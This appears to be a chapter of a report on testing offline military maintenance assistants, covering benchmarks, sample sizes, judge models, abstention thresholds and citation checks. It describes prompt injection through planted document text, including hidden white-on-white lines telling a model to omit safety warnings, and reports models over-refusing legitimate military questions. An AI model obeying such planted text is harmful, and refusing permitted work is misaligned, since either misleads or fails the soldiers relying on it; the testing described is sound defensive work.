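The embedding model should stay fixed for the whole deployment. Changing it makes every stored embedding useless, so the unit would need the new model and a complete new index before it could search anything.

When a manual contains a dangerous error, the publisher may need to withdraw the passage before the corrected text is available. It can send a signed notice, and the software can hide the passage until the new text arrives. If only voice communication works, an operator can read out the manual and page numbers, and the crew can mark the page on the device and in the paper copy.

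## Testing the system before it is fielded

An assistant can perform poorly even when its model is sound and its library is accurate. In the truck-manual study, for example, fault-finding was less accurate with search and a language model than with search alone. A force therefore has to test the parts together, on the device that soldiers will carry.

*Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024), from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), divides testing into four areas. Model testing measures the model and its data. Systems integration testing examines how reliably and securely the model works inside a larger system. Human systems integration testing examines how well people can work with that system. Operational testing tries the whole system on representative missions in a realistic environment, against realistic adversaries. Most published results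 on military language models come from model testing.

### A test plan with stopping rules

The plan below would suit a maintenance assistant that answers from manuals. Its sizes and limits are suggestions, not an official standard. Whoever accepts the results should set the limits before seeing any scores, because a limit is tempting to relax once the tool has missed it.

| Test | How to run it | Result that should stop fielding |
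|---|---|---|
| Real user questions | At least 300 questions from mechanics and repair tickets, with an expert's answer and page number for each | Any error that could injure someone, more errors overall than the agreed limit, or no gain over plain search |
| Consistency | 50 of those questions in four wordings, each asked four times | A torque, pressure or voltage that changes between tries |
| Unanswerable questions | 100 questions whose answers are not in the library | An invented figure or procedure |
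| Outdated or conflicting sources | Old and new editions of 50 pages, side by side in a copy of the library | An old value presented as current |
| Hostile text | Documents with planted instructions to the model | An answer that follows a planted instruction |
| Whole device, network off | Soldiers use the actual device for a full shift | A function that needs a connection, or answers too slow for the task |

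After a failure, the developer should fix the cause and the testers should write new questions. If the testers reuse the old questions, the system may pass because the developer fixed only its answers to those questions.

The test set needs real questions because invented ones, like the complaints in the truck-manual study, tend to be too tidy. It also needs questions whose answers draw on more than one page, such as one about a fault whose repair depends on a table in another chapter. *RAGnaroX* (2026), which describes a locally hosted assistant, reports that the assistant's search found only about half of the relevant passages for such questions. The set should also include legitimate questions about weapons and violence, which general-purpose models may refuse to answer. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) report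 that these models refused between a quarter and nearly all of the legitimate questions that Army veterans had picked as likely to be refused.

### MilBench and the limits of multiple choice

An early Army testing effort was much narrower. Ruiz and Sell judged the first two versions of TRACLM, their family of Army models, by reading the replies to a standard set of prompts. In 2024 they introduced MilBench, which scores a model automatically on multiple-choice questions. Four of its five military tasks have 10,000 items each and test skills such as picking the missing word in a sentence. The fifth has 577 questions from West Point and the Army's professional schools.

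Grading multiple-choice questions takes little compute because the model has to produce only one token for each. MilBench takes the model's five most likely tokens and uses the highest-ranked one that is a valid answer.

TRACLM's score on the bank of exam questions rose from 31.5 percent in its first version to 57.7 in its second and 69.9 in its third. Another model built on the same base as the third version scored 60.8, so the Army training probably helped. But Llama 3, a general-purpose model of similar size, scored 72.9 without that training. With 577 questions, each score has a margin of error of nearly 4 points, so the gap between Llama 3 and TRACLM's third version is too small to show which is better. TRACLM had its clearest lead in judging whether one sentence follows another, a task mechanics don't need an assistant for, where it scored 85.6 percent to 59.5.

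The test format can also distort scores. In a yes-or-no paraphrase task, guessing would get about half the answers right, but the much larger Mixtral model scored 43.8 percent. That suggests the model favored one answer or did not reply in the expected form. Some of the exam questions also came from online study guides, so models may have seen them in training.

Multiple-choice tests can't show how a model handles a conversation. Ruiz and Sell found that the second version of TRACLM struggled with follow-up questions, a weakness that a test of separate questions would not reveal. A soldier using the model also has no list of answers to choose from.

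### EdgeRunner 20B against GPT-5

The October 2025 evaluation of EdgeRunner 20B used written answers, which are closer to what a soldier would get from the model. FitzGerald and colleagues compared the model with GPT-5 on four test sets, at three levels of reasoning effort. A former Army cyber expert wrote the 142 cyber questions without AI help. AI helped produce the other three sets, and three Army officers with more than 45 years of combined experience vetted them. The paper does not report how many questions the officers rejected or how often they disagreed.

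The table compares EdgeRunner 20B with GPT-5 at the same effort level, using the paper's error figures. "Fewer" means that EdgeRunner 20B made fewer errors. In the paper, a difference counts as a win when the p-value is below 0.05 and as a tie otherwise.

| Test set | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combat arms, 180 questions | 5% fewer, tie (p = 0.752) | 27% fewer, tie (p = 0.102) | 35% fewer, win (p = 0.023) |
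| Combat medic, 446 questions | 8% fewer, tie (p = 0.574) | 32% more, tie (p = 0.082) | 69% more, loss (p = 0.002) |
| Cyber, 142 questions | 24% more, tie (p = 0.512) | 39% more, tie (p = 0.420) | 9% fewer, tie (p = 0.805) |
| General military, 5,000 questions | 5% more, loss (p = 0.002) | 5% fewer, win (p = 0.003) | 5% fewer, win (p = 0.005) |

EdgeRunner 20B had three wins, seven ties and two losses, which is impressive for a model that runs on a laptop. Neither model had documents to search or standing instructions, so the results reflect what the models had learned in training. EdgeRunner's product also retrieves passages and cites them, and a buyer would have to test that separately.

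The questions also differ from those a mechanic would ask. In the published example from the medic set, the question is what a medic should do to prevent disease under a particular Army publication, and the reference answer is one general sentence about assessing, coordinating and advising. Many different replies could earn credit on that question, whereas a torque value is either right or wrong. FitzGerald and colleagues were still preparing test sets on vehicle and aircraft maintenance.

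The vendor, EdgeRunner AI, created its own tests and keeps them secret for national security reasons, though US service members and civil servants can request an audit of the questions and methods. Secrecy also prevents other developers from training on the questions. But EdgeRunner AI made both its training data and most of the test questions with versions of the same pipeline. It searched for exact and near matches between the two and removed them. That search would not necessarily catch two differently worded questions about the same paragraph, so an auditor should check for those first.

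### A tie is not proof of equality

In their summary, FitzGerald and colleagues describe EdgeRunner 20B as matching or exceeding GPT-5 with at least 95 percent statistical significance, apart from the two losses. Only the wins support that description, because a tie means the test detected no difference, which can happen when the models are equally good or when the test is too small.

On the combat medic questions at medium effort, the local model made 32 percent more errors. The p-value of 0.082 means that two equally accurate models would differ by at least this much in about 8 percent of such tests, not that the models are probably equal. Working back from the p-value gives a 95 percent range of roughly 4 percent fewer errors to 68 percent more. For the cyber questions at medium effort, the range is from less than half as many errors to more than twice as many. On the general set, a 5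 percent difference counted as a win or a loss because that set had 5,000 questions.

On the medic test at high effort, the local model made 69 percent more errors than GPT-5 and lost the comparison, which makes it harder to believe that the two are really equal at medium effort. At low effort, however, the local model made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5. A medical buyer would need more test questions to determine whether the models are equal.

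The paper doesn't report the actual error rates, so "32 percent more" could mean 4 wrong answers in a hundred instead of 3, or 40 instead of 30. Its standard errors narrow the range. With 446 questions, the standard error for GPT-5 could be as large as reported only if GPT-5 got at most about 5.5 percent wrong. The gap at medium effort was therefore at most about two extra wrong answers in a hundred. Whether that is acceptable depends on how serious those errors were, and the paper doesn't break errors down by severity.

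A buyer who wants evidence that the two models perform equally well should first decide how much worse the local model is allowed to be, for example 20 percent more errors. The local model passes if the whole plausible range for the increase in errors lies below that limit. It would pass easily on the general set at medium effort but fail on the medic set, where the range extends to 68 percent.

### How many questions are enough

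Suppose a tool answers 180 independent questions without an error. If its true error rate were 1.7 percent, it would still have about a 5 percent chance of doing so, because 0.983 to the power of 180 is about 0.05. The test therefore rules out error rates much above 1.7 percent, but not lower ones. Dividing 3 by the number of questions gives approximately the same limit. A single error in the 180 would raise the limit to about 2.6 percent.

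Comparing two models takes many more questions. For the usual standards (a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference), the number needed for each model is roughly

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. For 5 and 7.5 percent, this gives 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.0694) ÷ 0.025², or about 1,470.

| What the tester wants to show | Independent questions needed |
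|---|---|
| Error rate below 5%, if no errors occur | 60 |
| Error rate below 1%, if no errors occur | 300 |
| Error rate below 0.1%, if no errors occur | 3,000 |
| A difference between 5% and 10% | 430 per model |
| A difference between 5% and 7.5% | 1,470 per model |
| A difference between 5% and 6% | 8,150 per model |

Asking both models the same questions can reduce the number of questions needed, because the models often fail on the same ones. If one model was right and the other wrong on only 6 percent of questions, about 750 questions would be enough to distinguish a 5 percent failure rate from a 7.5 percent one.

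A unit can probably collect 300 good questions but not 3,000. It should therefore test the most dangerous subjects separately. If only ten of the 300 questions concern brakes and the system answers all ten correctly, its error rate on brakes could still be as high as 26 percent. For a short list of critical torques and pressures, it's better to test every value than a sample.

Repeating a test question adds less information than asking a new one. EdgeRunner 20B answered the 180 combat arms questions three times each, which makes 540 answers. But if a model has learned a wrong fact about mortars, it will probably repeat the mistake all three times, and the repeats don't test what it knows about machine guns. The more strongly the results of repeated tries are correlated, the less the repeats add. If the correlation between tries at the same question is 0.8, the 540 answers provide about as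 much information as 540 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.8), or about 208, independent questions. Counting all 540 as independent would make the result look much more certain than it is.

### Consistency across repeats and rewordings

Testers can measure consistency by repeating questions in different words. A mechanic who asks for a tire pressure on Monday and rephrases the question on Friday should get the same figure. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested this kind of reliability in 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. They wrote 544 questions that people find easy, in 136 families of four. Each family has an original question and three variants that change the names, order or layout, and sometimes the correct answer.

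They asked each question six times and used the results to calculate how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, which requires 16 correct answers in a row. This is a demanding standard. If a model gets one question right on five of six tries, the chance that four tries picked at random from the six are all correct is only one in three.

| Model | Correct on a single try | All 16 tries in a family correct |
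|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6% | 41.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The five best models averaged about 97 percent on a single try and 85.8 percent on the stricter measure. Their errors were concentrated in particular questions. If the errors had been spread evenly and at random, the models would have completed only about 60 percent of the families. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on every try, and the other half from questions it sometimes got right. Repeating a question can expose the second kind of error but not the first, because a model that is wrong every time looks consistent.

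These figures probably overstate the problem for a text-only maintenance tool. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some model had failed during development, and more than half of those questions include images. Visual mistakes made up 73 percent of the wrong answers. On question families without images, the nine best models scored 83 to 97 percent on the strict measure. But the weakest models in the table are smaller, cheaper ones, so a model that fits on a laptop may do worse.

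Test results also depend on the model's reasoning effort setting. Changing Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low effort lowered its strict score on mathematical and rule-following tasks from 97.5 to 55.1 percent. A unit that lowers the setting to save time has to test the tool at that setting.

The consistency test in the plan produces 50 × 4 × 4 = 800 answers. It would take under four hours at the 17 seconds estimated earlier for a short answer on a MacBook Air, or 32 hours with the longer conversations and reasoning that EdgeRunner AI assumes. Software can make the model choose the most likely token every time, which removes most of the variation between repeats. The answer may still change with the wording, so more of the testing time should go to rewordings than to repeats.

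### Who grades the answers

Simple software can grade a multiple-choice test, but written answers are harder to grade. *As We May Search* (2026) compared four small local models with a cloud model on 300 questions. Exact-match scores were low partly because the answer key contained bare words or numbers and the models replied in sentences. Many developers therefore use a judge model, a language model that compares each answer with an expert's answer.

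The judge for EdgeRunner 20B was Selene 1, a version of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 trained to grade answers. It received the question, EdgeRunner's answer and the reference answer, wrote out its reasoning, and marked the answer correct, partly correct or incorrect. FitzGerald and colleagues used the standard prompt from Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, which makes the method easier to repeat. They don't report how often the officers would have given the same grades.

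Judge models with similar training can agree on the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. In a 2026 study of refusals by FitzGerald and colleagues, three judge models sorting answers into categories agreed with one another 98.6 to 99.4 percent of the time, but the researchers had not yet compared them with human graders. In earlier trials, a single judge had marked many complete answers as refusals because the subject matter triggered its own safety training. The team solved this problem by first searching each answer for phrases typical of a refusal and sending the judge only the answers that contained them.

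Kelly and colleagues had a second model check every question that any of the 18 models had failed. It found that about 3 percent of the answers marked wrong might have been acceptable, so the first judge was rarely too strict. The audit covered only failures, so it could not show how often the first judge had passed a wrong answer, which is the more dangerous mistake for a maintenance tool.

A total score can hide the judge's mistakes. Suppose 15 of 300 answers are wrong, and the judge passes three of those and fails six correct ones. It then counts 18 errors, close to the true 15, but one of the three wrong answers it passed may give an incorrect brake pressure.

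More specific instructions make the judge's task easier. For *WARBENCH*, the battle-scenario test described earlier, three military law experts turned legal principles into checklists, and three judge models applied them, deciding yes-or-no items by majority vote. All three judges were also among the nine models under test, which created a conflict of interest. A maintenance checklist could cover whether the answer names the right variant, includes the warning and gives the steps in order. Ordinary software can compare numbers and units.

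An expert who has not seen the judge's marks should regrade a sample that includes at least 100 answers the judge passed. Even if the expert finds no mistakes in those 100, up to 3% of the answers the judge passes could still be wrong. The expert should therefore grade every answer on the critical list.

### Missing answers, conflicting pages and hostile text

A good assistant has to recognize when its library doesn't contain the answer. The refusal study gives some idea of how models behave without documents. One of its sets has 1,047 questions written by a model, many of them unanswerable because they use invented terms or leave out essential details, such as which aircraft carrier is meant. None of the 31 general-purpose models cited a lack of information for more than 12.4 percent of the questions, and four answered more than half. FitzGerald and colleagues don't say how many questions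 were unanswerable, so these figures can't be converted into error rates.

Testers can make a more precise test from the real questions by asking each one twice, first with the complete library and then with the page that answers it removed. The tool should answer the first time and decline the second. This also exposes a tool that declines too often, which would score well on a test made only of unanswerable questions. The remaining pages should include some close matches to the question, like the drawing that led the model in the aircraft-manual study to invent a procedure.

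*WARBENCH* tested how models handle conflicting sources by replacing 20, 40, 60 or 80 percent of the facts in a scenario with contradictory reports from apparently credible sources, using the same replacements for every model. A maintenance tester can adapt this method by putting an old edition beside the current one, then adding one, two or three field reports that repeat the old value to see how much repetition it takes to change the answer. If the question does not specify the equipment variant, the tool should ask which variant is meant or show both values with their labels.

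A document can contain hostile instructions as well as false facts. The model receives the question and the retrieved passages together as text, so it can treat a sentence in a document as an instruction. An attack that exploits this is called prompt injection. For example, someone could add a line to a field report that tells the model to leave out safety warnings. Testers should plant harmless instructions in each kind of document the tool accepts, including scanned pages, and check whether any answer changes. Some of these instructions should be in text that a person wouldn't notice, such as white letters on a white page.

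The sample-size arithmetic doesn't apply to this test because it is valid only if future questions resemble the tested ones, and an attacker will look for wording that the testers did not try. If the tool resists 50 planted instructions, that is useful evidence that it can resist crude attacks, but it does not establish a failure rate for skilled ones.

### The whole device with the network off

The final test should use the exact model file, library and settings that will be used in the field. *WARBENCH* shows how much compression can change a model's behavior. On a gaming laptop, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model complied with the laws of war in 31 percent of cases at 16 bits, but in only 7.5 percent at 4 bits. Compressing it to 4 bits made it faster, but an answer still took 17 seconds on average, and fewer than 15 percent of the compressed models' answers met the paper's five-second limit.

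Testers should switch the device off, disconnect it from every network, and restart it, because some programs work offline only until they next need to check a license or download a component. A traffic monitor can show whether the device tries to connect to anything. Testers should then record answer times at the end of a long session, when the device is hot and the battery is low. They should also cut the power during a library update. Soldiers who did not help develop the tool should ask the questions, at night and wearing gloves if that is how they will use it.

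The Brazilian Air Force's pilot is one of the few published tests of an offline military assistant on a portable computer. In *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations*, Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) compared their own system with four image analysts on ten multiple-choice questions about a target-identification manual, which the analysts could consult. Three analysts scored 10 out of 10 and one scored 8. The system also scored 8 and finished in 7.1 minutes, while the analysts took 15 to 42 minutes.

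The model's score of 8 out of 10 matched only the lowest human score, though the paper describes it as matching the human score. With ten questions, a score of 8 is consistent with a true accuracy from 44 to 97 percent. The reported time came from a mode in which the model gave only the letter of its answer. When it had to justify its choices, which the paper considers essential for checking them, it took 20.3 minutes, longer than the fastest analyst.

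| Model | Score and time per question, letter only | Score and time per question, with justification |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 7/10, 3 seconds | 5/10, 44 seconds |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion | 8/10, 43 seconds | 8/10, 122 seconds |
| DeepSeek-R1, 14 billion | 8/10, 142 seconds | 8/10, 228 seconds |

The two larger models did not fit in the laptop's 8 gigabytes of graphics memory, so the computer had to keep moving data between graphics memory and main memory, causing a delay that a test in a data center would have missed. Dantas and colleagues suggest that the smallest model got more questions wrong because it had to write a justification, but they also changed a setting that controls randomness, and a difference of two questions could be due to chance. The analysts have not yet used the assistant in their work. The team plans to have them write the same kind of reconnaissance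 report with and without it, which would be a much better test of its value.

### Official guidance and outside testing

Official guidance covers parts of this plan. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) drafted practices for running automated tests of language models and took comments until March 2026, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Its companion, AI 800-3, offers statistical models that often measure the uncertainty in test scores more precisely than current methods. A third document, a draft from August 2026, is closer to what a military unit needs. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method that organizations can use to build tests around their own objectives.

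The gaps are mostly in areas that matter to a field unit. Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), a guide to automated evaluations, does not cover how to write tests, how to interpret results, or adversarial testing. CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024) presents the generative AI toolkit, which the Pentagon has had since December 2024, as a way to put the department's guidelines into practice. A unit cannot learn from any of these documents what error rate to accept for a brake repair.

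Independent testing is also at an early stage. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST has started a program that tests models on questions their developers have not seen, but that the program will begin with models that interpret images. A military buyer can use the same approach without waiting for NIST. The buyer's mechanics can write the questions, keep them from the vendor, and run them on a device with its network hardware disabled. They should save some questions for testing the next version, since the vendor will learn from any failures they report.

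## Checks the device makes on each answer

Testing estimates how often an assistant is wrong, but a mechanic can't use that estimate to determine whether a particular answer is wrong. The device therefore has to check each answer as it generates it, then show or withhold it. Withholding an answer for lack of support is called an abstention, to distinguish it from a refusal on safety grounds.

### One question through five checks

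Suppose a mechanic asks for the oil capacity of a 10-kilowatt generator that reached the unit after the laptop last synchronized. The library has only the manual for the 5-kilowatt version, which takes less oil. The device should reply that it doesn't have the answer. The question can meet five checks on the way:

1. **Match threshold.** The search scores how closely each passage matches the question. If even the best score is below a set limit, the device stops and the language model never runs. The oil table for the 5-kilowatt version scores high because nearly all of it fits the question, so the question passes.
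2. **The model's own abstention.** Standing instructions tell the model to answer only from the supplied passages, and otherwise to reply with a fixed word such as "unanswerable". The model may notice that the table is for another version, or it may give the table's figure.
3. **Output validation.** Ordinary software checks the form of the reply. It rejects a reply that is empty, or one that cites passage 7 when the model received three. A wrong capacity in a well-formed sentence passes.
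4. **Citation check.** Software confirms that the quoted words or figure appear in the cited passage. They do, so the answer passes again.
5. **Support check.** A second model reads the passage and the answer and judges whether one supports the other. It can catch the mistake only if the statement it receives mentions the 10-kilowatt version.

| Check | What it catches best | Does it rely on the answering model? |
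|---|---|---|
| Match threshold | Subjects missing from the library | No, it relies on the embedding model |
| Abstention | Missing subjects and some missing facts | Entirely |
| Output validation | Empty or malformed replies | No |
| Citation check | Invented quotations and page numbers | Partly, because the model chooses what to cite |
| Support check | Claims that go beyond the passage | Not if a different model does the checking |

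A model that misreads a table when answering may misread it again when reviewing its answer, so the independent checks are useful even when they are crude.

### Missing topics and missing facts

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis measured these checks on their Raspberry Pi 5 in October 2026, with the network off and the 950 Wikipedia passages described earlier as the library. They used 300 questions from SQuAD 2.0, a public set of questions about Wikipedia articles, in three groups of 100. Questions in the first group had answers in the library. The second group was about seven articles that the researchers had left out, so those topics were missing entirely. The third group was about topics in the library, but people had written each question to look answerable from a passage that doesn't contain the answer.

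Three 4-bit Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, answered every question using the three best-matching passages. The 3-billion-parameter model also ran with one passage and with five, for a total of 1,500 answers.

The researchers used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to describe how well a score separates two groups. If a tester draws one answerable and one unanswerable question at random, AUROC is the chance that the answerable one has the higher score. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 means the score separates the groups perfectly.

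| Questions | Average best match score | Held back by the threshold | AUROC against answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 0.60 | 9% | |
| Missing fact, covered topic | 0.56 | 28% | 0.68 |
| Missing topic | 0.44 | 88% | 0.97 |

The threshold was good at detecting missing topics but poor at detecting missing facts, because a match score measures only whether a passage is about the right subject, as the 5-kilowatt oil table is.

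Even a cruder score, the number of a question's words that appear in the passage, shows the same pattern. In *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) tested this count on SQuAD 2.0. It scored 0.993 at telling answerable questions from unrelated ones, on a scale that reads like AUROC (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The score fell to 0.573 when the unanswerable questions were written to look answerable from the passage. A vendor can therefore make a threshold look excellent by demonstrating it with off-topic questions. A buyer should test it with questions about a machine that is not in the library but is closely related to one that is.

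Chen and colleagues also built a stronger check that runs before the model answers. It combines three signals: whether the passages cover every part of the question, whether any passage offers an answer, and whether a small language model rates the passages as sufficient when given them together. The check scored 0.837 across six datasets, while a leading commercial model that they asked directly scored 0.784. On its weakest dataset, the check scored 0.684. It took only 37 milliseconds per question on a graphics card.

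A threshold also applies only to the scoring method it was set for. The Brazilian Air Force's assistant discards passages that score below 0.1 and keeps at most five, according to Dantas and colleagues. Its scores come from a model that reads the question and passage together and are on a different scale from the Raspberry Pi's, so the 0.1 threshold cannot be compared directly with the Raspberry Pi's 0.50.

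### What models decline by themselves

On the Raspberry Pi, all three models declined to answer 91 to 99 percent of questions on a missing topic. When only the fact was missing, the smallest model declined 47 percent of questions, the middle one 66 percent and the largest 71 percent.

Other experiments found similar or worse results. Chen and colleagues told 12 open-weight models (135 million to 32 billion parameters) to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered 40 to 99 percent of the questions that should have received that reply. They also declined up to 30 percent of the questions that the documents did answer.

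*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026), the test closest to the new generator, gave 27 models the online encyclopedia for the video game Minecraft as it stood in March 2025, then asked about items that the encyclopedia documented only later. With retrieved pages, the models responded that they lacked the answer 56 percent of the time on average. Larger models answered ordinary questions more accurately but were no more likely to respond that they lacked an answer.

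Some models answered that the new item did not exist. When asked how much protection copper horse armor gives, one replied that the game had no such item, so it would provide zero points, and that golden armor provides seven. A mechanic standing beside a 10-kilowatt generator would not believe that it doesn't exist, but might believe that a new part number is invalid.

Training can make a model more cautious, but it can also make the model decline questions it could answer. Thakur and colleagues found that one such method raised correct abstentions by Qwen2.5-3B from 36 to 89 percent, but the trained model attempted only 44 percent of the questions it had the pages to answer. The untrained model's 36 percent is far below its 66 percent on the Raspberry Pi. The two tests used different questions and instructions, so a unit can't rely on an abstention rate from someone else's test.

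Accuracy on answered questions does not show how often a product answers when its documents lack the answer. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) compared three commercial RAG products, one of them sold by the authors' company, CustomGPT.ai. When the products answered, all three were right 97 to 98 percent of the time. But on 18 questions whose answers were not in the documents, they answered anyway in 17, 22 and 98 percent of attempts. CustomGPT.ai's product had the lowest rate, although the sample was too small to distinguish it from the second-lowest.

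### What output validation changed

The smallest Qwen2.5 model often produced a citation marker with no answer after it. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis added a rule that treats such a reply as an abstention. The rule cut the model's risk, which they define as the share of answered questions that it did not answer correctly, from 0.81 to 0.46.

The improvement came from counting empty replies as abstentions, which left the number of false statements at 23. Of 300 replies, 160 were abstentions, 27 were right, 23 were wrong and 90 were empty. The risk is (23 + 90) ÷ 140, or 0.81, if the empty replies count as answers, and 23 ÷ 50, or 0.46, if they count as abstentions.

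The rule is still worth having. It takes almost no time, it removed no right answers, and a soldier is better off with "no answer found" than with a bare citation. It also lowered the largest model's risk from 0.36 to 0.29. But a vendor could describe the smallest model's result as a 43 percent cut in errors, so a buyer should ask whether the number of false statements fell.

### Citations and support checks

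A citation check works only if the model cites properly, and smaller models often don't. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) asked models to back each clinical claim with an exact quotation. Three lightweight models left more than 40 percent of their claims without one. One of them tended to put its citations at the end of the answer, and another added uncited summaries. Software that withholds uncited sentences would withhold much of what such a model writes.

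A quotation can also be genuine but irrelevant. On the Raspberry Pi, the 7-billion-parameter model answered 23 questions for which the needed fact was missing, and 22 of those answers matched words in the retrieved passages. Its correct answers matched at the same rate, 96 percent. Checking for matching words therefore catches an invented torque value but misses a real value that belongs to a different bolt.

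The support check is meant to catch that case. Software turned each question and answer into a statement, so "What is Warsaw's symbol?" and "the mermaid" became "Warsaw's symbol is the mermaid". A small model trained to judge whether one text follows from another then compared the statement with each passage. The check did little better than guessing, with an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.64. About a tenth of the correct answers scored below 0.001, so keeping 90 percent of correct answers required a threshold close to zero. Added to the other checks, it caught at most 5 more of the 100 missing-fact questions, withheld 3 to 7 correct answers, and typically took more than two seconds.

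Feretzakis and Papaspyridis attribute part of this to clumsy rewriting, since the software fell back on a generic sentence for a quarter to a third of the answers. A larger checking model might do better, but it would take memory and power that the answering model could otherwise use.

Published support rates are hard to compare because checking models differ in which citations they flag as unsupported. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) ran several of them on the same cited sentences. The unsupported share ranged from about 3 percent to 18 percent, and one checker accepted 60 to 80 percent of the citations that another flagged. A vendor's claim that 97 percent of citations are supported means little unless the vendor names the checker. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) found that models checking legal references accepted citations to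 the right case but the wrong page, a weakness that matters for manuals.

### Three billion parameters or seven

The 3- and 7-billion-parameter models look equal on one measure and far apart on others.

| Measure, with three passages | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Reply contains the right answer | 75% | 75% |
| Reply closely matches the right answer's wording | 31% | 74% |
| Typical length of reply | 12 tokens | 2 tokens |
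| Missing-fact questions declined, model alone | 66% | 71% |
| Missing-fact questions declined, with validation and threshold | 72% | 84% |
| Risk among answered questions, with both | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Right answers left, with both | 67% | 68% |
| Typical time per question | 22 s | 50 s |
| Estimated energy per question | 174 J | 399 J |
| Memory after the first question | 3.8 GiB | 8.7 GiB |

Most of the gap in the second row is probably due to answer length. The stricter measure penalizes extra words, and the smaller model wrote sentences where the larger one gave a name or a date. A mechanic may not mind a full sentence, but a longer answer leaves more room for false statements. The models tied at 75 percent, but each correctly answered 16 of the 100 answerable questions that the other got wrong, so either could actually be about ten points better.

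With both checks on, roughly one in three of the smaller model's answers was wrong, compared with one in four of the larger model's. That difference in risk should be weighed against time and battery use. Neither error rate would be acceptable for brake repairs, but a third of the questions were designed to draw wrong answers.

The 3-billion-parameter model did best with three passages, answering 75 percent of answerable questions correctly, compared with 45 percent with one passage and 52 percent with five. The search found the right passage 98 percent of the time with either three or five, so the two extra passages added nothing useful on average. With five, the model declined more answerable questions, made more mistakes on the rest, and took 36 seconds instead of 22. Thakur and colleagues saw a related effect when they let models trigger further searches. Correct abstentions fell from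 56 to 46 percent, and accuracy rose by less than one point.

### Setting the threshold

A stricter threshold stops more wrong answers but also withholds more right ones. The right setting depends on how many withheld right answers a unit would accept to avoid one wrong one. Do Rosario and colleagues show that if this number is *k*, the tool should answer only when its chance of being right is at least *k* ÷ (*k* + 1).

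In a hypothetical example, a tool with no threshold answers 900 of 1,000 test questions correctly and 100 wrongly. A wrong answer does as much harm as withholding 2 right ones in a low-stakes task, such as finding the right form, and 20 in a high-stakes task, such as setting a fuel pressure. The net benefit of a threshold is the number of wrong answers it avoids, multiplied by 2 or 20, minus the number of right answers it withholds.

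| Setting | Wrong answers avoided | Right answers withheld | Net benefit, low-cost task | Net benefit, high-cost task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mild | 40 | 30 | +50 | +770 |
| Strict | 70 | 200 | −60 | +1,200 |
| Never answer | 100 | 900 | −700 | +1,100 |

The mild setting suits the task where errors are less serious, and the strict setting suits the task where they are more serious. Moving from mild to strict withholds another 200 answers, of which 170 (85 percent) are right. That is above the 67 percent the formula requires for giving an answer in the first task, but below the 95 percent it requires in the second.

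Even under the strict setting, 30 of the 730 answers shown are wrong. If showing one wrong answer is worse than withholding about 23 right ones, the best policy is to display the manual page instead of generating answers.

A unit can fill in this table by running its own test questions at several settings. The real tradeoff may be less favorable than the invented one. On the Raspberry Pi, adding the threshold to the 3-billion-parameter model's other checks stopped answers to about 6 of the 100 missing-fact questions but also withheld 8 correct answers.

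### Why a model's stated confidence is a weak guide

Asking a small model to rate its own confidence is simpler, but the rating says little about whether the answer is right because it is nearly always high. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters gave near-maximum ratings more than 90 percent of the time, whether their answers were right or wrong.

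Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, gave five small models hard exam questions with ten choices each. The models got 16 to 29 percent right, but their stated confidence averaged 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy. On easier questions, stated confidence was usually no worse than the models' internal probabilities at indicating whether an answer was right. Stated confidence is therefore least reliable on hard questions, where a soldier most needs a warning. With one wording of the questions, one model rarely produced a confidence number that software could read.

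A model's stated confidence can still be unreliable when it is given documents to work from. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, tested four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with retrieved passages. The average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right exceeded 40 percentage points. Adding irrelevant passages beside the correct one made the models more confident.

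The way developers score models may be part of the cause, because a test that gives no credit for "I don't know" rewards guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that each test question state a confidence target and a penalty for wrong answers, so that a model scores better by abstaining when it is unsure.

A local model offers a better signal, because software on the device can read the probabilities that the model assigns to its own tokens. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) found that these probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.86, even in a model with 1 billion parameters. They still don't measure truth, because a model that copies the 5-kilowatt capacity from the table it was given would probably assign each digit a high probability.

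### What calibration guarantees

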